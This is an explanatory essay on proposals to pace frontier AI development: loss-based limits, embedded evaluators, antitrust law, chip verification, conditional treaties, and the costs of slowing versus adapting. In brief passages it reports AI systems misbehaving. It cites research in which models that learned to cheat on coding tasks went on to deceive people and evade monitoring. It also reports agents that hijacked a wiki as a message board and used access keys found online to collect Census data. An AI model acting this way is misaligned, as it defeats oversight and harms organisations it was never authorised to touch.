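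Altman and Brockman favour perplexity as the measure. A language model is first trained to predict text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece, called a token. If a model always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). If he uses natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2.

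Loss has practical advantages. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Researchers can also forecast it, so a company could know before a large training run whether the model was likely to cross a limit.

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's loss curve, which developers rarely share, and offered to work with OpenAI on common measures. But he argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, because it measures only the first stage of training. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a model learns to write code, solve scientific problems and carry out long tasks.

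Kaplan's published figures show the size of this omission. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina, lists them for several older OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's internal capability index.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Such a limit would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may teach models to exploit faults in the scoring. The Sina article cites Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring.

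A company could also game a limit on loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any Z in the test text, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. Auditors would easily catch that, but they might find it harder to judge a company that changed its training data or objective and said it had scientific reasons.

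Even honest companies can get different losses per token for equally good models. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. One model divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.90. The other divides it into 1,250 tokens and gets 0.72, which looks close to Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an unadjusted limit would restrict Anthropic sooner. OpenAI staff replied that an adjustment was easy. They are right, since both companies could divide the total loss by the number of characters, but somebody has to write that adjustment into the rule and check it.

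Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be useful, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. But they also think companies may already have base models good enough to reach a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone, in which case a perplexity limit would come too late to prevent it. It looks more promising to combine measures, with compute as the main limit because outsiders can check it without seeing the model. Capability tests could be used to stop a model that turned out to be dangerous below that limit, and perplexity would serve as an early warning.

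### Setting the limit and lifting it

Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Many developers now monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes down as it works, but Pachocki expects this to become less reliable. He would have companies stay below the first threshold until they had, for example, a successor to that method.

Such a condition is better than a date, because a date can arrive before the safety work is finished. But it can be hard to tell when a company has met the condition. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that researchers are unlikely to find out soon. If so, a developer that wants to continue will be tempted to accept weak evidence. The agreement could guard against this by keeping the limit in place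 until an outside body with no stake in the next model confirms that the condition has been met.

Lifting a limit can also be dangerous, because companies keep discovering better algorithms that they can't fully use while it is in force. If algorithms improve threefold a year and a perplexity limit lasts two years, a company could train with nine times the effective compute it had used before on the day the limit ends, even without new chips. Larsen and colleagues call this stored progress an overhang. A thief or a company that broke the agreement could also use it.

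The limit still has some value despite the overhang, because it gives researchers two years that they may use well. But the overhang is a good reason to raise the limit in small steps, with time after each to find faults, and to include algorithmic research in the agreement. Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates some kind of overhang. For instance, if companies moved compute away from research, they could later move it back.

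Anthropic's waiting period is a small trial of a different sort of limit. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable successors. If Anthropic finished such a model every 90 days and all its research stopped during the wait, each cycle would take 104 days and progress would be about 13 per cent slower. The real effect must be smaller, because staff and older models keep working. Amodei calls the waiting period experimental. It would at least give evaluators two weeks to find a serious fault.

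The postponed training run is a larger concession. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei considers the six-week delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei is probably right, but this also suggests that one company can do little alone without falling behind.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

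An embedded evaluator can watch a model during training, whereas an annual auditor would see only records. Amodei's evaluators would check that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess alignment. They would be useful for pacing because a rival could trust an outsider's report more than the company's own. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would monitor how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute.

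These figures would be more informative than a benchmark score to someone worried about self-improvement. Lorica likewise expects that in 2027 the share of development work done by AI and progress in monitoring will deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

METR has already tried something close to this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, though Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. That worry is legitimate, because publishing a better research method would defeat the purpose of pacing. But the redactions mean that a rival or a citizen has to take METR's word for the conclusions. METR had at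 least secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, doubts that such an arrangement can stay independent. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) he accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting companies design their own supervision. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf replies that supervisors sit inside banks because the government requires it under threat of heavy fines, whereas a company can remove an evaluator it has invited. He thinks the better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

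Money adds to the problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with similar skills who worked alongside those employees for $80,000 would sooner or later apply for one of their jobs. If evaluators earned comparable salaries instead, the money would probably come from people with a stake in the company.

Karpf also argues that each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. Anthropic dropped a safety commitment in February, which supports his argument. The two have since moved closer on self-regulation. Amodei wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company's defection is enough to endanger the public.

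A law could answer most of Karpf's objection. It would require every frontier developer to pay a levy to a public body, which would choose the evaluators, pay them competitively and rotate them between companies. Evaluators would have to wait, say, two years before taking a job with a company they had examined. They would report to a regulator who could read the redacted evidence. Until such a law exists, embedded evaluators are mainly useful for finding problems that the company wants to find.

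### Why rivals can't simply agree

American antitrust law could prevent AI companies from agreeing on a limit so that they slow down together. It generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they supply, since such agreements usually leave customers with worse products or higher prices. A pacing agreement would deliberately make next year's models less capable than they would have been under competition.

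Good intentions are a poor defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. A judge might treat an agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe differently, but no company's lawyers could promise that.

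Subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs say most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's essay within hours. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement and argue that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers nationwide.

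Public approval of an essay is fairly weak evidence of an agreement, because none of the four companies had accepted a specific limit. The Altman–Brockman proposal would bring the companies closer to what the plaintiffs describe if they agreed on a common threshold.

According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. But a company that slows down by itself falls behind its competitors, so the remaining option is to go through the government. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver that would allow safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one.

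A waiver would have to specify what the companies may discuss. It should allow them to discuss test methods, incidents and limits on training, but not prices, customers or launch dates. Their agreement still wouldn't bind a company that refused to join. A law that set the limit directly would bind that company too, and nobody would need to prove afterwards that an agreement among rivals had been lawful.

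### How one state can check another

No court can enforce an agreement between the United States and China, so each would have to rely on what it could find out about the other. Satellites and electricity records can reveal a large data centre but not how its chips are being used. To learn that, countries need inspectors on site or chips that produce evidence of their own use.

Inspectors can count the chips, compare serial numbers with sales records and interview staff. They can also trace the network cables to confirm that none joins two groups of chips that the owner has declared separate. But they can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is answering customers' questions or training a new model.

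Inspectors could check a training record using digital fingerprints, which are short codes that a computer calculates from a larger file. Chips would regularly record a fingerprint of the model held in their memory. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the model, but the owner can't later substitute a different model without producing a different fingerprint. Inspectors would choose some fingerprints at random and watch the owner repeat the training that led to them. If the new fingerprints match the old ones, the record is probably genuine. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a version of this scheme in 2023.

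Inspectors could look for a hidden run by checking a random sample of chips rather than every chip. If the run uses a share *f* of the chips and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance that they miss it is (1 − *f*)^*n*. If the run uses a tenth of the chips, 30 checks reduce that chance to about 4 per cent. If it uses only 1 per cent, inspectors need about 315 checks for the same chance of missing it.

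A chip can also help prove where it is. A trusted computer at a known place sends it a signed message, and the chip replies. Light covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within that time can be at most 150 kilometres away. Slow networks make the estimate less precise, but they can't make a distant chip appear closer than it is.

These methods work only on chips that inspectors know about and that owners haven't tampered with. Chinese officials would also suspect that an American chip reported more to Washington than the treaty allowed, and American officials would suspect that Chinese engineers had altered the chip's records. Both sides would need to inspect the chip's design, and perhaps attach a separate monitoring device that they had built together.

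Better verification can also endanger the country being inspected. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an agreement needs enough openness to prove compliance but not so much that it endangers that country, and that often no level of openness does both. In one of their cases, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, American intelligence used United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, so Iraq's fear of inspectors was partly justified as well as a cover for cheating.

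Disclosing information about AI could be dangerous in several ways. A list of data centres and their power supplies would also be a list of targets for the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Records of how the armed forces use their chips could reveal which weapons depend on AI and how well they work. A country that proves it has no secret project also shows that it is behind, which might embolden a rival that had been cautious because it overestimated that country.

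Countries can reduce this exposure. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state cover sensitive equipment during an inspection as long as it shows its compliance another way. An AI agreement could let inspectors confirm that a training run stayed below the limit without learning what the model was for. Governments could also start with civilian data centres, which contain most of the chips, and accept a small military exemption. The exemption would have to be too small for a frontier training run and shrink as algorithms improved.

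### A treaty that takes effect when danger comes close

In 2024 Otto Barten, who directs the Existential Risk Observatory, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Its members, including at least the United States and China, would promise to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) develops the idea further. It proposes rigorous oversight for any project above a compute threshold. Auditors would examine the models and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause a project if it judged the risk unacceptable.

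A treaty is easier to sign if the halt depends on a trigger. Suppose a government thinks the danger is exaggerated, values a halt at −100 and puts the chance of ever reaching the trigger at 5 per cent. For that government, a conditional halt has an expected value of only −5, compared with −100 for an immediate one. A government that considers the trigger likely gains much more protection from the same text, so the two can sign for opposite reasons. The draft treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence, by contrast, would begin restricting development at once, so governments would have to agree about the danger first.

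The hard part is deciding whether the condition for a pause has been met. The country in the lead will have the most to lose from a halt, and its experts will find reasons to doubt the tests, which may well be ambiguous. A treaty that required every member's consent to a pause would probably fail for this reason, as the Baruch Plan's negotiators foresaw when they argued about the veto.

A safer design puts the burden of proof on the project. Any run above the threshold would stop at a fixed point and resume only after the institutes approved it, so ambiguous evidence would lead to a delay. The members would also need their inspectors, registries and chip records working long before any trigger, because nobody can build such a system in the few weeks after an alarm.

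### A suspected breach, from first sign to response

Suppose countries A and B have agreed to limit every training run to 10^27 operations, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra is thought to have used. They must declare all large runs, and they have registered their large data centres.

On day 60, B's analysts notice that a site in A, registered for serving customers, draws a steady 150 megawatts day and night. Similar sites draw less when people sleep. Agents may be working overnight, or the site may serve several continents, so the analysts first estimate how much harm it could have done. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site could have about 100,000 chips. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run would take 289 days to reach the limit. A run that began 60 days ago would have used about a fifth of the permitted compute.

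This calculation gives B reason to respond calmly at first. A may have failed to declare a run, but it can't yet have exceeded the limit at this site, and B has more than seven months before A could.

**Day 67.** B has privately asked A for an explanation, and A replies within the agreed week that the site serves overseas customers. A provides network records, but the traffic seems too small for 100,000 chips, so B asks for an inspection.

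**Day 81.** Inspectors from both countries and a neutral third country arrive. A covers the labels on some military equipment, which the agreement allows. The inspectors check the fingerprints of 30 randomly chosen chips and find that 12 belong to an undeclared training run. A's officials say the company running the site hid the run from them too.

**On day 105**, after ten days on site and two weeks of review, a joint commission concludes that someone broke the duty to declare. It can't tell whether A's government knew, but the immediate remedy is the same either way. The company stops the run, inspectors seal the chips and stay on site, and the site receives no new chips for six months. A also has to fine the company under its own law. Nobody can prove that the company has deleted every copy of the half-trained model, so the inspectors watch the other sites large enough to continue its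 training.

If A refuses, B and the other members stop supplying it with chips and equipment. Withdrawal from the agreement comes last and requires notice, which gives both sides time to reconsider. The agreement doesn't allow B to train an equally large model in response, because although this would remove A's advantage, it would also start a race after a single breach.

In this case, the remedy comes 45 days after the first sign, and the whole breach lasts three and a half months. That is within the 5.4 months of the invented example, so cheating would not have been worthwhile. The result depends heavily on hardware speed. If the site were ten times as fast, the run would reach the limit on day 29, a month before B's analysts noticed anything. A and B would then have to monitor the chips continuously, or set the limit so far below the dangerous level that a single successful breach would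 not cause a catastrophe.

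## Weighing the cost of slowing against adaptation

A limit that every developer obeyed would delay the benefits of AI along with its dangers. Some people who take the dangers seriously would therefore rather prepare society for advanced AI than slow it down. The choice depends on what people would lose during a delay and what they would learn or build in the meantime.

### Learning by building and by waiting

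The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a company whose technology may turn out to be good or dangerous. People can find out by developing it further, but they can't undo that step if the news is bad. They can also find out by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear, but waiting postpones any benefits. The model has five main variables:

- *l* is the level of the technology at time *t*. It can rise or stay the same, but never fall.
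- *θ* is 1 if the technology is good and 0 if it is dangerous. Nobody knows which at the start.
- *v* is society's payoff in each period. It rises with *l* if the technology is good and falls with *l* if it is dangerous.
- *u* is the company's payoff, which gives more weight to large gains, or less weight to harms, than society's does.
- *β* is the weight of the next period relative to the present one.

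Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator's best rule is an "adaptive speed limit", a ceiling on *l* that the regulator revises as evidence arrives. Below the ceiling, the company is unrestricted and pays nothing. No other rule guarantees society a better result when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or how much harm it ignores. If the technology has a finite number of levels, this is also the only such rule that the regulator never has reason to replace.

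In an invented example, a technology has an 80 per cent chance of being good, and society's payoffs in each of two years are as follows.

| | Good technology | Dangerous technology |
|---|---|---|
| No use | 0 | 0 |
| Limited use | 10 | −10 |
| Full use | 30 | −80 |

Suppose the second year counts 90 per cent as much as the first, and a year of limited use reveals which kind of technology it is. Full use from the start is worth (0.8 × 30) − (0.2 × 80) = 8 a year, or 15.2 in total. Limited use is worth only 6 in the first year. In the second year, society moves to full use only if the technology is good, and that policy is worth 22. The total is 6 + (0.9 × 22) = 25.8. Not using the technology at all in the first year is worth at most 21.6 in total, even if waiting reveals which kind it is. The best ceiling therefore allows limited use in the first year.

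A company that bears only a quarter of the harm would expect 38 from full use at once and about 29 from starting small, so without the ceiling it would rush. The regulator doesn't need to know the company's share of the harm to set the ceiling. If the company privately discovers a danger and stays below the ceiling, that also benefits society, which would have suffered more than the company.

The answer changes if even limited use is very harmful. If limited use of a dangerous technology causes a loss of 40 a year, starting small is worth only 14.4, and waiting is best as long as we learn in the meantime whether the technology is dangerous. If we learn nothing by waiting, full use at once is best. The case for a pause is therefore strongest where small trials are dangerous and we can learn about the danger just by waiting.

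Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results extend to cases where waiting also gives people time to make a technology safer. If safety work during the year of limited use had a one-in-four chance of making a dangerous technology good, the value of starting small would rise from 25.8 to 27.6.

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume a regulator can observe the level of the technology and enforce the ceiling. Their model has only one company, so no competitor can overtake a developer that obeys. They leave open where the ceiling should be and who should set it. They think a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because further scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

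### Cures and growth postponed

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the strongest case that delay does great harm. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if everyone's risk of death fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is *x*, building it at once raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

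These thresholds compare building superintelligence now with never building it, but most proposals for slowing would only delay it. At 170,000 deaths a day, a one-year delay would lead to at most about 62 million deaths that superintelligence could have prevented, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the people now alive. So a year's delay would save more of these people than it lost if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. This overstates the deaths from delay, because it assumes that superintelligence would end all these deaths on the day it arrived.

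Slowing AI could also have a large economic cost. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and define explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year. If annual growth would otherwise have jumped from 3 to 30 per cent, delaying the jump by a year would leave output about a fifth lower in every later year of the boom.

People lose the most from slowing AI when a rule stops them from using existing models, or when a temporary pause becomes permanent because nobody has set a condition for ending it. They lose less when a rule restricts only the research that produces stronger models. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a company cuts the share of its compute used to improve capabilities from 64 to 19 per cent and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 per cent.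 Customers would wait longer for better models, but meanwhile they could use the existing ones much more.

### An advantage for less careful developers

A pause may also move development to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative states. If the pause exempts national security, work could shift to military projects, which Bostrom expects to be less transparent and perhaps less competent at making AI safe.

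The problem is worst when one country stops all its frontier research and leaves its models easy to steal. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) proposes limiting research while companies continue to deploy AI. Parrack, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. One leading American laboratory might have 3.5 times as much as its Chinese rival, which Parrack thinks would make its research about 1.9 times as fast. If so, it could cut its research compute by about 70 per cent and still match its rival's pace.

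The nine-to-one estimate may be too high. Mantell and Stewart's figures on compute sold since 2022 imply a ratio of about seven to one. America's advantage would also matter less if China pooled its compute while American companies kept theirs separate, or if Chinese developers copied American discoveries. But slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with worse algorithms to steal, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026).

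Rushing can also cause delays. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks, although nobody knows how many.

A research limit therefore gives rivals less of an advantage if it leaves the country enough research to keep up, applies to military projects, and comes with better protection against theft. An agreement that also binds rivals would reduce the advantage further.

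### Power over the chips

Strict controls on compute could give whoever runs them enormous power. Inspectors may need to know what people are using AI chips for, whereas uranium inspectors don't need to watch everyone who uses electricity. Officials could deny compute to a political opponent's company or secretly exempt an ally's company from the controls. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could require a strong control apparatus and push society in a more totalitarian direction.

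Suppose controls would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 5 per cent but add a 6 per cent chance of a permanent dictatorship. Anyone who considers the two outcomes equally bad should reject the controls. Nobody has good estimates of either effect, but a plan is incomplete if it accounts only for the reduced risk of catastrophe.

The danger is greatest when one agency approves individual uses in secret, holds its powers indefinitely and exempts the armed forces. It is smaller when the rules cover only very large groups of chips and inspectors check the size of a training run without reading its contents. A legislature could also require several independent bodies to approve any refusal, let companies appeal to a court, and make the agency's powers expire unless legislators vote to renew them. An international agreement could make it harder for one government to abuse the system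 by giving inspectors from rival countries access to the same sites.

Doing nothing can concentrate power too, because a few companies already own most of the world's AI compute.

### The case for adapting instead

The main alternative to slowing combines ordinary regulation with resilience, a society's ability to withstand shocks and recover from them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how quickly people and organisations change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast AI transforms society.

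Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Even if AI greatly speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials still take years. They want to find ways to speed up drug testing without making it less safe, instead of treating the present system as fixed. They expect institutions in many other fields to need serious reform as well.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, society has more time to adapt than the models' rapid progress suggests. Regulators can watch how people use AI, find out which harms actually occur and write rules for them. Hospitals, banks and software makers can prepare for attacks. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think society needs defences that don't depend on every developer being careful. A repaired computer system, for example, resists an attack whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese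 one or no AI.

Resilience also helps if forecasts of superintelligence are wrong. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to resemble earlier technologies. Better disease monitoring or backup power would be useful either way, and neither requires a government to decide who may train a model.

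Kapoor and colleagues also doubt many forecasts of recursive self-improvement. Most tests of it use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI has advanced quickly on these. In the group's own first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers AI agents produced.

This is a strong argument against assuming that every new capability will immediately transform society, but it also weakens the case against slowing. If clinical trials and hospital budgets determine when patients benefit, delaying the next model by a few months will do those patients little harm. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", and object mainly when people make preserving the status quo a goal in itself.

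### Disasters that need nobody's permission

A hospital has to choose an AI system, train its staff and satisfy regulators before patients benefit, whereas an attacker can cause harm without anyone else adopting the technology. The need for people and organisations to adapt may therefore delay AI's benefits much more than its worst harms.

Resilience can greatly reduce the harm from a disaster if people build it beforehand. Suppose someone uses AI to make a disease that spreads unnoticed until 100 people have had it, and the number of cases then doubles every five days. After 100 days, about 105 million people have had it. A vaccine that AI designed on the first day would be too late for most of them if testing and manufacturing took 100 days. But if masks, clean indoor air and early testing made cases double only every ten days, about 102,000 people would have had the disease by then.

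The incidents of 2026 partly support both sides. OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and collected US Census data with access keys they found online. Parrack reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about such activity. Those organisations had not invited the agents in, so being slow to adopt AI did not protect them. They survived, though, and now know more about their weaknesses.

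Recovery is much less certain if an AI system escapes human control and can resist attempts to stop it. Whether institutions could prepare in time depends heavily on how quickly AI can improve itself. Amodei's view that AI is already speeding up its own development could be right despite the rejected research papers, because agents may save researchers a lot of time on programming and experiments even if they can't write a good paper alone.

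Ordinary regulation and resilience work well against harms that start small or that people can repair, but poorly against a catastrophe that spreads within days, unless the defences are already in place or the dangerous system doesn't yet exist. Slowing development could give people time to build those defences.

### What the extra time would be for

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. Running a dangerous model adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk at each step. A slower developer takes the same steps but spends more months running dangerous models.

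Slowing can therefore increase the danger if nobody uses the time well. In Gan's main scenario, limiting capability research to 7.7 per cent of compute raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing.

Gan derives a test for a short pause, after which development resumes at its old pace. The pause reduces the risk if *m* × *A* is greater than *w*, where *A* is the total danger still ahead, *m* is the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and *w* is the danger of running the current model for another month. In the scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. At the start, a month's pause removes about 50 times as much danger as it adds. After about month 16, it adds more than it removes, because the current model is already very dangerous and little of the danger remains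 ahead.

If a developer paused for a year at the start and moved its research compute to safety, the risk would fall from 75 to 15 per cent. But this result depends partly on an assumption about how much safety research reduces the risk, which supporters of a pause need to prove and nobody has measured. Gan based the assumption on a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 per cent.

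Gan's method can still show how productive the research needs to be. Suppose the risk at full speed is 10 per cent, the top of the 5 to 10 per cent range of medians in surveys of AI researchers. If each month of safety research removes 8.3 per cent of the later danger, as in the scenario, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk to about 4 per cent. That reduction is far more than the 0.75 percentage points needed to outweigh a year of ordinary deaths. If the research is only a tenth as productive, the risk falls to about 9.2 per cent and the delay roughly breaks even.

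A regulator may want to promise both a low monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year. In Gan's scenario, it can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as the forecasters assumed. If it is 69 per cent as productive, one plan that works is to put all compute into safety for a year and then resume development, still without serving customers. The final risk is 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of service. But a company with Anthropic's commitments to buy compute could hardly survive the first 30 months, when customers would get no service.

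Under many combinations of assumptions in Bostrom's models, the best course is to move quickly until superintelligence is ready to deploy, then pause for months or a few years so that researchers can study the real system. In Gan's scenario, an early pause is better unless stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings lose their value. If research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start the pause is about month nine. But waiting until then lowers the final risk only from 30 to 27 per cent, so pausing too early adds little risk in this model.

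Slowing AI development would also allow time for work other than safety research. Parrack wants companies to use that time to protect their models against theft by foreign states, which they are not on track to do. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap on compute for capability research from January 2027 would gain a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more durable system.

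Amodei's pacing plan depends on a year or two being enough time to greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If Lifland is right, a slowdown in the United States alone can't provide enough time, even if researchers use it well.

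### Facts the two sides dispute

Better evidence could settle part of the argument between slowing and adapting.

| Question | Answer that favours slowing | Answer that favours adapting | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast can AI improve itself? | Months are enough for a dangerous jump | Open-ended research remains a bottleneck | Repeated tests of whether agents can do whole research projects |
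| Can society recover from the first serious failure? | Not from a fast pandemic or an escaped system | Usually, if it has prepared | Emergency exercises that measure how long detection and repair take |
| How productive is safety research? | A year removes much of the danger | A year changes little | Methods that still work on later, stronger models |
| How quickly do benefits arrive? | Institutions delay them anyway | New models quickly save lives | The time between a new capability and its wide use |
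| Do rivals keep going? | They slow down too, or can't catch up | They soon take the lead | Their progress after an American delay |

A person can agree with advocates of slowing AI development on one question and disagree with them on another. For example, someone who expects AI to improve itself quickly but thinks safety research achieves little has less reason to want a one-year pause than a long international halt.

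Some of the disagreement is about values. Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, and those who are old or seriously ill have more to gain from fast AI development than a healthy 20-year-old. Future generations would lose little from a delay of a few years but would never exist if humanity died out, so anyone who gives them much weight should accept a longer delay for the same reduction in risk.
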